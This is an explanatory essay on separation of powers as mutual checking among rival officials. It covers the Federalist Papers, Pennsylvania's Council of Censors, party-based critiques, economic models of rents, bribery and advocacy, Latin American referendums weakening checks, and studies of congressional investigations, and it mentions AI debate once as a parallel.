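# Separation of powers as mutual checking between rivals, and the conditions it depends on

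## Madison's argument for setting officials against each other

The separation of powers is the division of lawmaking, executive and judicial power among bodies staffed by different people. A legislature makes general rules, an executive carries them out, and courts settle how they apply to particular cases. Constitutions that separate powers usually add checks and balances, which are powers each branch holds to block, expose or punish what another branch does, such as a president's veto of a bill or a legislature's power to remove a judge. Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguishes the two terms, though people often use them interchangeably. The distinction matters because a state could assign the three functions to three separate bodies and still give none of them any power to interfere with the others.

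James Madison thought that a state like that would not stay divided for long. In the winter of 1787–88 the American states were deciding whether to ratify a constitution that a convention in Philadelphia had drafted the summer before. Madison, who had sat in that convention, was defending the draft in New York newspapers alongside Alexander Hamilton and John Jay. All three signed themselves Publius, and their essays became known as *The Federalist*. Numbers 47 to 51, which appeared between 30 January and 6 February 1788, form one continuous argument. (Hamilton also claimed 50 and 51, though most scholars credit Madison with the whole run.)

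Madison wanted to prevent encroachment, in which one branch takes or uses power that belongs to another. He proposed that officials police one another, with each having the means to resist encroachment and a personal reason to do so. Whether this works depends on whether officials have that reason, and whether it lasts when they belong to the same party or otherwise want the same thing.

### Why written limits do not enforce themselves

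Opponents of the draft constitution complained that it mixed the powers of the branches, since the president could veto bills and the Senate had a say in treaties and appointments. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that the powers should be separated. He called the holding of all power in the same hands, whether by one person or many, elected or not, "the very definition of tyranny". But he disputed how much separation was needed. The critics relied on the French writer Montesquieu, who had taken England as his model of a free constitution. In England the king could refuse any law and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament served as the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu allowed the branches some part in each other's work, and objected only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another.

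Madison then went through the state constitutions and found some mixing in every one he examined, including those that declared the branches forever separate. Virginia's legislature chose the governor and filled all the principal executive and judicial offices. He accepted some overlap but complained that no state had adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation it had on paper.

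Some overlap between the branches is part of the remedy. Yuval Levin's *The Separation of Powers*, a modern account, explains that branches with no contact could not restrain one another, so each gets a small role in the others' business, enough to obstruct them but not to take over their work.

Most of the states had simply written down the boundaries between the branches and trusted officials to respect them. Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), called such clauses "parchment barriers". One of his two examples of their failure was Virginia, where Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that legislators had decided many cases that belonged to the courts and were getting into the habit of directing the executive. Jefferson explained that judges and executive officers were unlikely to object because they depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. If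 they did object, the legislature could pass its decision as a statute, which would bind them.

The other example was Pennsylvania, where an official inquiry found that legislators had passed many bills without the printing that the constitution required, violated the right to jury trial, changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and taken over court cases. The executive had broken the constitution too. The war explained much of the executive's conduct, but Madison added that most of its other breaches matched what the legislature was known to want. In those cases the two branches were breaking the rules together, so neither had reason to complain about the other.

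In both examples the legislature overreaches, and Madison expected the same danger in any republic with a limited executive. He argued that legislators' powers are the broadest and least precisely limited, so they can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure. They also control the money, including other officials' pay. Speaking for the people gives them confidence, and their assembly is large enough to feel the passions of a crowd but small enough to act on them. Under a powerful hereditary monarch, however, he wrote that people are right to regard the executive as the source of danger, and the same reasoning applies to whichever branch is strongest.

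Jefferson had proposed that voters correct breaches of the constitution through an elected convention, which any two branches could call by a two-thirds vote in each. Madison, in *The Federalist 49* (1788), saw merit in this for great occasions but rejected it for regular use. He argued that frequent appeals to voters would weaken the respect that a constitution gains with age and stir up public passions. More seriously, he thought legislators would usually win these disputes, because they are numerous and have friends and relations everywhere. They would also win seats in the convention and so judge their own conduct. Even when the legislature's guilt was too plain for that, he expected party attachments and the influence of prominent men to decide the verdict, regardless of the merits.

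### The steps of Federalist 51

Having ruled out both declarations and appeals, Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), looked for a remedy in the relations among officials. He argued that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose legislators, the executive and judges through entirely separate channels. Madison relaxed it for judges because they need special qualifications, which the method of selection should favour, and because he thought their permanent tenure must soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Court records can test this last prediction about how judges behave.

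Madison next argues that if legislators could cut the pay of a judge or the chief executive, that officer's independence in every other respect would be in name only. The Constitution prevents this by forbidding Congress to reduce a sitting judge's pay or to change a president's pay during the term.

Officials who are independent of the other branches have one less reason to give way to them, but they still need the power to resist and a reason to use it. So Madison, in his central sentence, also calls for "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". The means Levin lists include the veto, the Senate's power to refuse appointments and treaties, impeachment, and the courts' power to halt some acts of the other two branches. Madison wanted each defence to be proportionate to the danger of attack.

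Madison's design relies on officials' self-interest. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he wanted each official's personal interest tied to the constitutional rights of his office. For example, a senator who enjoys being important will resist a president who governs without the Senate, because being bypassed makes the senator less important. The senator thus defends the constitution, though he may not care about it. Madison conceded that this was an unflattering view of human nature, but answered that angels would need no government. He did not explain what would make officials feel their branch's losses as their own, and later critics have charged that he had no mechanism to offer.

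Madison thought the principle applied in private affairs as well as public ones, wherever someone arranges offices so that each holder checks another. AI safety researchers have since proposed a similar method called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner.

Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control on government. Rivalry among officials was one of what he called "auxiliary precautions", which experience had shown to be necessary as well. Having two controls complicates any test of his theory, because when a president stays within bounds, fear of the voters may be the only cause. The controls can also affect each other, since a legislator who wants re-election has to consider how voters at home will react to a fight with the president.

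Madison held that the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, so the branches could not be equally strong. He proposed dividing the legislature into two chambers, elected in different ways and connected as little as their common work would allow, which sets up a rivalry inside the strongest branch. Strengthening the executive was harder. Madison doubted that an absolute veto, seemingly the natural defense, would be altogether safe or sufficient on its own. An executive might abuse it on extraordinary occasions, and on ordinary ones might lack the firmness to use so drastic a power, in which case it would not restrain the legislature.

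The Constitution instead gives the president a veto that two-thirds of both chambers can override. Madison also suggested a link between the executive and the weaker chamber, evidently the Senate, whose members might then defend the executive's rights without abandoning those of their own branch. This arrangement was delicate because senators close enough to the president to protect the office might stop guarding against it.

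### Party and Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

Madison's best evidence on the effects of party came from Pennsylvania's earlier attempt to enforce its constitution by another method. The state's 1776 constitution gave all lawmaking power to a single house and executive power to a president and council. It also created a Council of Censors to watch over both. Every seven years, voters would elect two censors from each city and county to serve for one year. Angus Harwood Brown, writing in the *American Journal of Legal History* in 2024, describes the Council of Censors as the first institution designed to enforce a written constitution.

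Lewis Hamilton Meader's *The Council of Censors* (1899) reprints the clause that set out the council's powers. The censors could send for people and papers, publicly censure officials, order impeachments, recommend that the legislature repeal unconstitutional laws, and, by a two-thirds vote, call a convention to amend the constitution. They could not strike down laws themselves, although Tristan New credits them with that power in *Referendum on the Revolution* (2019).

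Pennsylvania elected only one such Council, which met in November 1783. The state already had two parties by then, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Pennsylvania* (2023). The Constitutionalists supported the constitution of 1776, while the Republicans, who were unrelated to today's party of that name, wanted to replace it.

In *The Federalist 50* (1788), Madison described what followed. Some of the leading censors were also party leaders. Several had held high office during the seven years under review, so they were judging measures they had themselves promoted or opposed; modern editors count fourteen former assemblymen among the censors. The Council also split into two fixed camps, and Madison found the same names on opposite sides of every question, however trivial or unconnected with the last. He argued that people who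 reason coolly about a variety of questions end up disagreeing with their friends on some of them, so a body whose sides never change must be driven by passion.

The Council of Censors' minutes largely support Madison's account, though his "invariably" was a slight exaggeration. On 19 January 1784 the members voted paragraph by paragraph on a report that called for a second legislative chamber, a governor with a veto, and judges who would serve during good behaviour. The minutes give a single list of names for all of those votes, with twelve men in favour and nine against. Two days later the same twelve voted to publish an address to the people, and the same nine and one other member opposed it. Another vote that day went thirteen to nine, so one member may have switched sides. Meader found only one occasion in all the proceedings when a member broke with his party.

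The change of majority is more telling than the roll calls. In January the Republicans outnumbered their opponents but fell well short of the eighteen votes needed to call a convention. They set aside a report on breaches of the constitution and concentrated on amendments. By late summer, as Meader recounts, they had lost three members and the Constitutionalists had gained four. The new majority took up the report in August, and in September it resolved, by fourteen to eight, that there was no absolute necessity for a convention. Apparently nobody had changed his mind, since January's ten opponents and the four newcomers add up to fourteen.

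Madison's claim that passion caused the split is less well supported than his description of the split itself. The January votes were all on parts of one programme, and New argues that the two parties held opposed and fairly coherent theories of government. Constitutionalists wanted the people's will to rule through a supreme legislature, while Republicans wanted power balanced among the branches. Two calm groups with those views could have split the same way. Under either explanation, if an observer can predict a censor's verdict on a breach from his party, the verdict tells the observer little about the breach.

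The Council did succeed in establishing facts. The list of Pennsylvania's breaches in *Federalist 48* came from its inquiry, and Madison reported that both sides accepted most of the facts but disagreed about what they meant. According to New, Republicans saw the legislature's abuses as proof that the constitution was defective, while Constitutionalists saw them as isolated lapses. The censors also could not enforce their decisions. Madison knew of no practice that those decisions had changed, and he believed that in one instance the sitting legislature had rejected the Council's reading of the constitution and prevailed.

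A check can block an action, as a veto, a refused vote or a court order does, or it can expose facts to voters or courts, as a hearing or an audit does. The censors had plenty of power to expose but almost none to block, so they depended on the willingness of legislators and voters, who had party loyalties of their own, to act on what they found.

Madison thought better membership rules would not have saved the scheme. He considered barring everyone who had held office during the period under review, but concluded that the work would pass to less able men from the same parties. The rule would keep members from judging their own conduct but not their party's. He also wrote that an end to parties "ought to be neither presumed nor desired", because it would imply either a universal alarm for the public safety or the extinction of liberty.

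Although *Federalist 51* came out the day after *Federalist 50*, Madison never asks in it what happens when members of one party staff two departments at once. He had come near the question in *Federalist 49*, where he observed that the legislature might win over another branch, or even a third of its members, and so defeat Jefferson's plan, but he chose not to dwell on it. His closest answer is the argument, late in *Federalist 51*, that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite for anything except justice and the general good. If he is right, no party should grow large and durable enough to control every department. If he is wrong and one party does, officials will still have the power to check one another but will lose much of their reason to use it.

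### What the design assumes

Madison stated some of his conditions outright and left others implicit. In plain words, the design counts on all of the following:

1. The checker owes neither job nor salary to the official under scrutiny.
2. The checker holds a power strong enough to meet the threat, and can use it in time to prevent the damage.
3. The checker can recognise an encroachment, including one that hides inside a complicated measure.
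4. The checker personally loses something when the branch loses power.
5. No shared loyalty or bargain makes it more rewarding to let the encroachment pass.
6. The official who loses the contest obeys the result.
7. Voters learn of serious abuses and punish them, even when the offender belongs to their own party.

Collusion is an arrangement, open or tacit, in which an official gains more from staying silent than from checking another official. It doesn't require a conspiracy, since a legislator may simply want the same laws as a co-partisan president (one from the same party) and may expect to share the blame if the president is disgraced.

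In the United States, government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and divided when the president's opponents control at least one chamber. The constitutional powers and the rules on pay and tenure are the same in both situations. The difference is whether the people who hold those powers want the president to succeed.

Pennsylvania's Republicans had already described the danger of one faction controlling both the legislature and the executive. In the report that the Council of Censors adopted in January 1784, they objected to letting the state's assembly and executive council elect the president by joint ballot. They warned that if one faction ever led a large majority in the assembly, the president it chose would have "nothing to fear" from the legislature and could hold exorbitant authority without properly answering for its use.

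## Theory: when self-interested officials will and will not check each other

Madison wanted each official's personal interest tied to the rights of his office, but he left open what would tie them together. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that nothing does so reliably in the United States, because officials' interests often follow their party more closely than their branch.

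### Party as the source of rivalry

Levinson and Pildes start by observing that a branch of government has no wishes of its own. Congress consists of 535 people who mostly want to win re-election and to see certain policies become law. Neither aim requires Congress to be powerful. A voter who likes the president's health bill is unlikely to thank a senator for delaying it to defend the Senate's rights. Even a member who cares about Congress's power has little reason to defend it alone, because that member would suffer all the political damage from a quarrel with the president but share the benefit with 534 colleagues.

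Party gives officials the personal stake that Madison was looking for, but it often gives them a reason to protect the other branch rather than check it. When a president is disgraced, members of Congress from the president's party lose votes and members of the other party gain them. Levinson and Pildes therefore expected Congress and the president to compete much as Madison hoped under divided government, and to cooperate under unified government, sometimes with almost no competition. Conflict under divided government can't show which theory is right, because both predict it. A better test is how Congress responds when the president encroaches on its powers while one party controls the presidency and both houses.

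Justice Robert Jackson had made the same point in 1952, in the Steel Seizure case. President Harry Truman had ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion supporting the ruling, Jackson wrote that "party loyalties and interests, sometimes more binding than law" extend a president's control into the other branches. Lawyers know the opinion better for its test of presidential power, in which a president's claim is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Jackson's remark about party makes the test harder to apply, because a Congress run by the president's own party may authorise an action only out of loyalty, whereas authorisation from a Congress run by the president's opponents is good evidence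 that an independent body considered the action acceptable.

If parties drive the rivalry, remedies have to work through parties too. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the minority party in Congress powers that normally belong to the majority, especially the power to open investigations. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of the lower house can require it to set up a committee of inquiry. Levinson and Pildes also considered protecting civil servants from the president's party and changing election rules to make parties less cohesive. They thought that courts find it easier to rule against the government when it is divided, a claim that can be tested against court records.

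The proposal for minority investigations gives a checking power to people who want to use it, but they can use it only to expose what officials do. A minority that can call witnesses still can't refuse the president money or pass a law, so its findings matter only if voters, judges or some members of the majority act on them. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors also depended on others to act on its findings.

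### Replies to Levinson and Pildes

Gregory Elinson, another legal scholar, has replied by pointing to conflict within parties. American parties are coalitions of factions, and a faction that dislikes its own president's programme can use the powers of Congress against it. The Senate that blocked Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937 had more than three Democrats for every Republican. Even under unified government, then, many people may be willing to resist the president, provided they hold positions from which they can block his plans and can survive the anger of their party's voters. The check should be weakest when the party in control is cohesive. Levinson and Pildes can accept most of this, since one of their own remedies was to make parties less cohesive.

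In defence of Madison, The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that members of Congress should be expected to protect their power as members of Congress. It calls a member who defends Congress only against presidents of the other party a "situational constitutionalist", and treats such behaviour as a breakdown of the separation of powers. "Expected" can mean either predicted or required. The claim makes sense as a standard of conduct, but it does badly as a prediction if the breakdown recurs whenever one party wins both branches, the pattern Levinson and Pildes described.

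A better case for Madison is that the office people hold affects how they act, even when they belong to the same party. A senator serves six years, answers to the voters of one state and may still be in office after the president leaves. A committee chair has influence only inside Congress, and that influence shrinks if the president learns to govern without Congress. So a senator and a president from the same party answer to different voters and stand to lose different things, though the senator still cares about the party.

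Rival parties in a legislature also sometimes set aside their competition and unite against another branch. Manzi and McDevitt try to explain why in *How Chilean Parties Strengthened Judicial Oversight of a Too-Strong Executive*. One plausible reason is that any party that might lose the next presidential election fears a very strong presidency. If so, legislators can share an interest in limiting the executive without feeling any attachment to the legislature itself.

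Both sides in this argument agree that officials respond to what they stand to gain or lose, but they disagree about how large the different stakes are. Economists have tried to work out how large a stake has to be before an official will behave well, and how that changes when two officials have to deal with each other.

### Why voters tolerate some theft

Economists use the word "rents" for public money that officials steal or spend on projects that only they want. Voters want rents to be zero, but a simple example shows why elections alone cannot eliminate them.

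Suppose a ruler controls 100 in tax revenue every term. The ruler can take all 100 at once, in which case voters throw the ruler out and nothing more follows. Or the ruler can take a smaller amount, r, every term and stay in office. Money later is worth less than money now. With a discount factor of 0.8, an amount that arrives next term is worth 80% of the same amount today, an amount two terms away is worth 64%, and so on. Taking r forever is therefore worth

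r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = r / (1 − 0.8) = 5r.

The ruler prefers to stay only if 5r is at least 100, so r must be at least 20. If voters announced that they would dismiss anyone who took more than 10, staying would be worth only 50, and the ruler would grab the 100. Voters do better by tolerating 20, because dismissal is their only punishment and the ruler must lose at least as much from it as the grab would bring in. Voters can allow a more patient ruler less, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the tolerable r falls to 10. They must allow much more to a ruler who expects to lose office soon anyway.

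The example assumes that voters see what the ruler takes and all vote on that basis. It also assumes that a dismissed ruler leaves. This is the sixth of Madison's conditions, and the one that a ruler who controls an army can most easily break.

### Dividing the budget between two officials

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini concluded that checks protect voters when the executive and the legislature want different things and neither can set policy without the other. Both conditions are necessary, because officials who want the same thing will agree to take it, and officials who don't need each other's consent will each take what they want.

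Extending the budget example, in a simpler form than the published models, shows both when officials will check each other and when they won't. Suppose voters want public services that cost 40. Under the single ruler they pay 60 in tax, of which 40 goes to services and 20 to the ruler. Now let a president set the total size of the budget and a legislature decide how to divide it, with no power to raise the total. If the president sets a budget of 50, the most the legislature can steal is 50. By the same arithmetic as before, it will refrain from stealing everything if it can keep a fifth of the budget, or 10, every term. That leaves 40 for services. Rents fall from 20 to 10, and the tax voters pay falls from 60 to 50.

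The president could still set the budget at 100, but the legislature would pocket the extra, and voters would dismiss the president, who would have gained nothing. The prospect of losing an ordinary salary is enough to make that a bad choice. Because the president sets the size of the budget and the legislature divides it, neither can both increase it and take the extra.

The gain disappears if the president and the legislature collude, even though the constitution still gives them separate powers. Behaving honestly is worth 50 to the legislature, since it collects 10 a term, so it will join a plot for anything above 50. The president has only a salary to lose and would settle for much less than the remaining 50. So they agree that the president will set the budget at 100 and the legislature will hand over part of the proceeds, which leaves both better off. To make this unattractive, voters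 would have to let the two take 20 a term between them, as much as the single ruler took.

Dividing power can even leave voters worse off than under one ruler. In the working paper *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), Persson and his co-authors warned that this happens when the division creates a "common pool" problem, in which several people draw on the same fund. In the example, suppose the president and the legislature can each spend from the treasury without the other's consent. Either one can take everything the other leaves. If each normally takes r, taking everything left brings in 100 − r, so each will settle for r only if 5r is at least 100 − r. The smallest r that meets this condition is about 16.7, or 33 for the two together, compared with 20 for a single ruler. The total is higher because each official must be given enough reason not to empty the treasury, and neither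 can stop the other from doing so.

In *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances* (2017), Alvaro Forteza and Juan Pereyra use an even starker division. The executive sets the total amount of rents, and the legislature then divides it between the two of them. The executive foresees that the legislature will keep everything, so it sets the total at zero. This result depends on the assumption that each branch dislikes seeing the other enrich itself. An executive who didn't care what the legislature took would have no reason to prefer zero to any other total, and one who was glad to see friends in the legislature take rents would choose a larger total.

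Persson and his co-authors later put a full legislature into the model, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, works through a version of it in a 2022 lecture, *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy*. Three districts each elect one politician. In the basic version, a randomly chosen politician proposes taxes and spending together, and the proposal passes if one other politician supports it. Voters in each district decide in advance how well off they must be to re-elect their representative. The proposer seeks the second vote from whichever district demands less, so the other two districts underbid each other until neither asks for anything extra. The proposer then needs to please only the voters at home, and the two politicians who made the deal keep some of the money.

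In the second arrangement, one politician proposes the tax rate, the legislature votes, and the result is binding. A different politician then proposes how to spend the revenue. Voters in the tax proposer's district want low taxes because they know the spending proposer will direct the money to another district. They can't insist on taxes as low as they would like, because their representative might then set the maximum rate, hoping to join the spending deal. The third arrangement resembles a parliamentary coalition. Two partners propose the whole budget together, either can bring down the government by refusing, and both share in what they raise.

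Putting total income at 100 and the discount factor at 0.8, the formulas in the lecture give these amounts:

| Arrangement | Taxes | Politicians' rents | Public goods and transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer for the whole budget | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Separate proposers for taxes and spending | 48 | 13 | 35 |
| Parliamentary coalition | 100 | 27 | 73 |

Rents in the first row are 27 rather than 20 because only the two politicians in the deal decide whether to grab everything. If voters threw all three out, the third would lose future rents too, but that loss doesn't restrain the other two. Splitting the proposals roughly halves the rents, as in the simple example, and the coalition brings them back to 27.

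But the separation leaves only 35 for public goods and transfers, although citizens keep the 52 that nobody taxes. Acemoglu notes that public goods end up even further from the best level than under a single proposer. The coalition provides more public goods because its two members have two sets of voters to please. Voters could therefore reasonably prefer different constitutions, depending on whether they mainly want honest government or good roads.

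The models have no parties. Each politician cares only about rents and re-election, and has no allies in another branch. The coalition is the closest equivalent to a unified government, since its members gain together from a larger budget. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier version of the working paper by Persson and his co-authors, warned that parliamentary systems need appointment rules that prevent collusion. But the coalition is only a rough guide to what happens when one party controls both the American presidency and Congress, because a vote can end the government in the model and they face no such vote.

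The clean split between taxing and spending is also unrealistic, because legislatures usually have a large say in both and presidents influence spending through the veto. Acemoglu told his students that the models are "fiddly", and that details such as functional forms may matter as much as the institutions. The models show that a well-placed division of powers can restrain selfish officials in principle, but not that any existing constitution divides powers in the right place.

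### The price of an inspector's silence

In the budget example, the president and legislature had to agree on how to share what they stole. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) examines such bargains in a model with three participants. An agent does work for a principal, and a supervisor reports to the principal on how it went. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the agent's work was easy, and can reveal or hide that proof but can't fabricate it.

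Suppose a contractor bills a ministry 100 for a road that cost 70 to build, and an inspector has the receipts. If the inspector says nothing, the contractor keeps 30, and so would pay up to 30 for that silence. The ministry therefore has to offer the inspector at least 30 for the receipts. But bribes are usually awkward to pay. If a third of the money is lost in disguising the payment, the inspector can receive at most 20 from the contractor, and a reward of 20 is enough. The ministry can also reduce what the contractor gains by hiding the true cost. It could agree to reimburse documented costs plus a small fee, though the contractor would then have less reason to build cheaply.

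This shows how strong the "personal motives" in the second half of Madison's formula must be. A checker's gain from exposing an abuse has to exceed what the offender can offer for silence, and that offer tends to rise with the size of the abuse. A supervisor who reliably reports small thefts may therefore be worth bribing when the theft is large.

In politics the voters are the principal, the president is the agent and a legislator can be the supervisor. Voters have no practical way to pay a bounty for each abuse exposed. They hardly need to pay a legislator of the opposing party, because damaging the president helps that party win elections. A legislator of the president's own party loses from exposing an abuse, and the president can also reward silence with appointments, campaign help or a signature on a favourite bill. The bounty needed to make such a legislator speak up could be very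 large.

Tirole assumes that people who collude keep their promises, although no court would enforce them. Strangers would have trouble doing this, but party members who expect to deal with one another for years have good reason to return favours. He also assumes that the supervisor can't fabricate evidence, which makes political opponents look more reliable than they are, since they can exaggerate. The model doesn't show how often supervisors actually collude, and this is hard to find out by other means because successful collusion produces no report.

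### Paying two people to argue opposite sides

A supervisor with a stake in the outcome may hide evidence, and one alternative is to use a neutral supervisor. But *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, gives a reason why a neutral investigator may find less than two partisans do, even when nobody is taking bribes.

In the model, a decision has a case for it, a case against it and a default if the evidence is balanced. The decision-maker can't observe how hard people work to find evidence, so their pay can depend only on what is decided. Suppose a government is choosing whether to expand a programme, shrink it or leave it as it is, and that a search for evidence in favour of expanding or shrinking it succeeds half the time. If only one search succeeds, the government moves in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves the programme alone.

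A single neutral investigator has to be paid to search for evidence on both sides. A bonus for leaving the programme alone won't work, because an investigator who does nothing would earn it. The bonus therefore has to depend on the government changing something. If each search succeeds half the time, an investigator who searches only one side earns the bonus half the time. One who searches both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, because evidence on both sides cancels out, and this also happens half the time. The second search doubles the work without raising the expected pay. An investigator who can search one side at a time will stop after finding evidence, since finding more on the other side would forfeit the bonus.

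Using two advocates avoids this problem. The government pays one only if it expands the programme and the other only if it shrinks it. An advocate who does no work never wins, while one who searches wins whenever that search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Any bonus worth more than four times the cost of the search is therefore enough to make both of them work, even though neither cares about the truth, and the government then hears the evidence on each side.

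This is the best theoretical argument for leaving oversight to a president's opponents. Their bias gives them a reason to investigate. It could also explain why an investigation by the president's own party may turn up little even if its members are honest. Someone who would rather not find anything has to be paid to search, and legislators aren't paid for what they find.

The result depends on how the government pays the advocates. If it could observe effort directly, it could pay a neutral investigator for the hours worked. The decision-maker also has to understand the evidence and weigh it fairly. A chamber whose majority has already made up its mind does not weigh it fairly, and the votes of the Pennsylvania censors show how little a well-documented finding may achieve there. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the arrangement is safer when the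 opponent has a fair chance of finding it independently. If both advocates want the same decision, for example because they belong to the same party, the government hears only one side of the case even though it pays them both.

### Why voters give checks away

In several Latin American countries, large majorities have voted to weaken the checks on their presidents. This conflicts with the account so far, in which checks protect voters. Voters gain when rents fall, so they ought to defend any arrangement that lowers rents.

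Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez president in 1998. He called an assembly to rewrite the constitution, and 72% of those voting approved the new one in December 1999. It reduced the legislature to one chamber and moved some of the legislature's powers to the president. In 2000 Chávez gained the right to rule by decree for a year without the legislature's approval, and he later gained it for two more periods of 18 months. In Ecuador, 64% of voters accepted a new constitution in September 2008. It let President Rafael Correa take control of monetary policy back from the central bank, suspend the legislature and run for two more terms. Four months later 61% of Bolivian voters approved a constitution that expanded the powers of President Evo Morales. His party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constitutional assembly, so he had to give up a single-chamber legislature and unlimited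 re-election.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that effective checks make a president cheap to bribe, because a president who can take nothing in office has little to lose. Where a rich minority is well organised and the law is weak, poor voters may therefore choose to remove the checks, preferring a president who steals some of their money to one whom the rich can buy.

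Their model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The president sets taxes and decides how much to transfer to the poor. Presidents care about their own income and the group they come from, so a president from the poor majority wants both to redistribute money to the poor and to keep some. With checks, a legislator can reallocate any rents, meaning money for politicians themselves, that the president sets aside. The legislator would take them all, so the president sets aside none and gives the money to the poor. Without checks, the president takes a share and gives the poor the rest.

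Then the rich may get a chance to bribe the president to redistribute less. An unchecked president already has everything arranged as he likes it, so the rich would not find it worth paying any bribe he would accept. A checked president has no rents, so even a modest bribe is attractive.

Suppose that 100 units are available for the poor, that an unchecked president would take 15 of them, and that a successful bribe by the rich would cost the poor all 100. Without checks, the poor get 85 for certain. With checks, they get 100 if the rich fail to organise a bribe and nothing if they succeed. The poor therefore do better on average without checks whenever the chance of a successful bribe is above 15%. This is more likely where incomes are unequal and taxes are easy to collect, because there is then more redistribution to protect. Where the rich can't organise a bribe at all, voters in this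 model prefer checks, as Madison did.

The result holds under some changes to the rules. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues replace the power over rents with a veto over every part of the budget, and the poor can still prefer to remove it. Adding chambers makes checks more attractive, because the rich have more people to bribe, but only if all the chambers represent the poor. Giving the rich seats in the legislature can make checks less attractive, because it reduces the president's rents further and so makes him cheaper to bribe.

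The appendix also covers the division between taxing and spending powers, which worked well in the budget example but can fail here. A president who expects a greedy legislature to keep all the revenue will set taxes at zero. That eliminates both the rents and the redistribution, so poor voters, who wanted the redistribution, may be no better off than if the money had been stolen. If politicians care enough about their own group to pass on some of the revenue, poor voters in this version always choose to do without checks.

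The evidence from the three countries is consistent with the model, but also with another explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues found many claims in the campaigns that an oligarchy was using the separation of powers, or its hold on the legislature, to control politics. They acknowledge that the presidents never explicitly said checks made them cheaper to bribe, though a candidate would be unlikely to say this. But voters who believed that the rich controlled the legislature would have wanted to weaken it whether or not they worried about how cheaply a president could be bribed.

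Forteza and Pereyra prefer a simpler explanation, in which checks block reforms that voters want. The president knows whether a reform is needed and campaigns for special powers to carry it out, while the legislature always opposes it. Granting the powers brings both the reform and rents, while keeping the checks prevents both. Suppose the wrong policy gives voters a loss of 1, and they think there is an 80% chance that the reform is needed. The expected loss is 0.2 with the reform and 0.8 with the status quo, so voters will accept up to 0.6 in rents to get the reform. A president known to favour reform in all circumstances can't change anyone's mind by calling it necessary, but voters who already think it is may grant the powers anyway, and will then sometimes accept rents for a reform they didn't need.

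Forteza and Pereyra use cases from the 1990s to separate the two explanations. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina had strong popular support as they manipulated the membership of their supreme courts and weakened other checks, while pursuing reforms such as privatisation that the rich favoured. The rich had no reason to bribe a president to abandon those reforms, so fear of such bribes can't easily explain why voters accepted weaker checks. Concern that checks would block reform can explain voters' support for both these presidents and the later left-wing ones.

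Forteza and Pereyra's explanation requires another branch that is obstructing the president. They defend this assumption by arguing that a legislature contains more views than an executive and that courts are naturally conservative, but they concede that the first point is weaker under unified government, which has been common in Latin America. A president whose party already controls the legislature doesn't need a referendum to get a reform through it. Voters may still be asked to weaken the courts, however, and the model can be rewritten with a court in place of the legislature. In a later paper, *Separation of powers with ideological parties*, Forteza and Pereyra (2021) model politicians and citizens who care about policy as well as rents. Such voters have a reason to tolerate a dishonest president of their own party if removing him would put the other party's programme into effect, and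 a legislator who depends on those voters has a reason not to act against him.

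## The record of the US Congress under unified and divided government

Levinson and Pildes expected Congress to pursue presidents of the opposing party and spare those of the majority's own party. Political scientists have tested this mainly by counting investigations, in which congressional committees can call officials to public hearings, question them under oath and demand documents. Congress has kept records of its hearings for well over a century. Control of the presidency and each chamber has changed many times in that period, while most of the relevant rules have stayed the same. If committees investigate much more under divided government, the rules are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

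### Why early and later counts disagree

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the first systematic count, the political scientist David Mayhew examined every two-year Congress from 1946 to 1990. He concluded that Congress passed important laws and conducted high-publicity investigations about as often under divided government as when one party controlled the government. He counted an investigation only if it made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days.

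That threshold may have hidden the effect of party. A scandal that stays on the front page for 20 days is hard even for the president's allies to ignore. Party loyalty should matter more in smaller affairs, which a committee chair can quietly choose not to investigate. David Parker and Matthew Dull included many of these and found 1,015 investigations between 1947 and 2004. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, which summarises their results, investigations were more frequent and lasted longer under divided government. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

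The effect of divided government also depends on the period. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler counted every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014 (nearly 12,000 days of hearings). They reported in a 2017 Good Authority article that Congress consistently investigated more under divided government, and that the gap was larger when the parties were polarised, or far apart on policy. The parties were polarised from 1898 to 1936 and have become steadily more so since 1981. Between those periods, conservative southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, and Congress regularly investigated the executive even under unified government. About three-quarters of the years Mayhew studied fall in this middle period, when party control mattered least.

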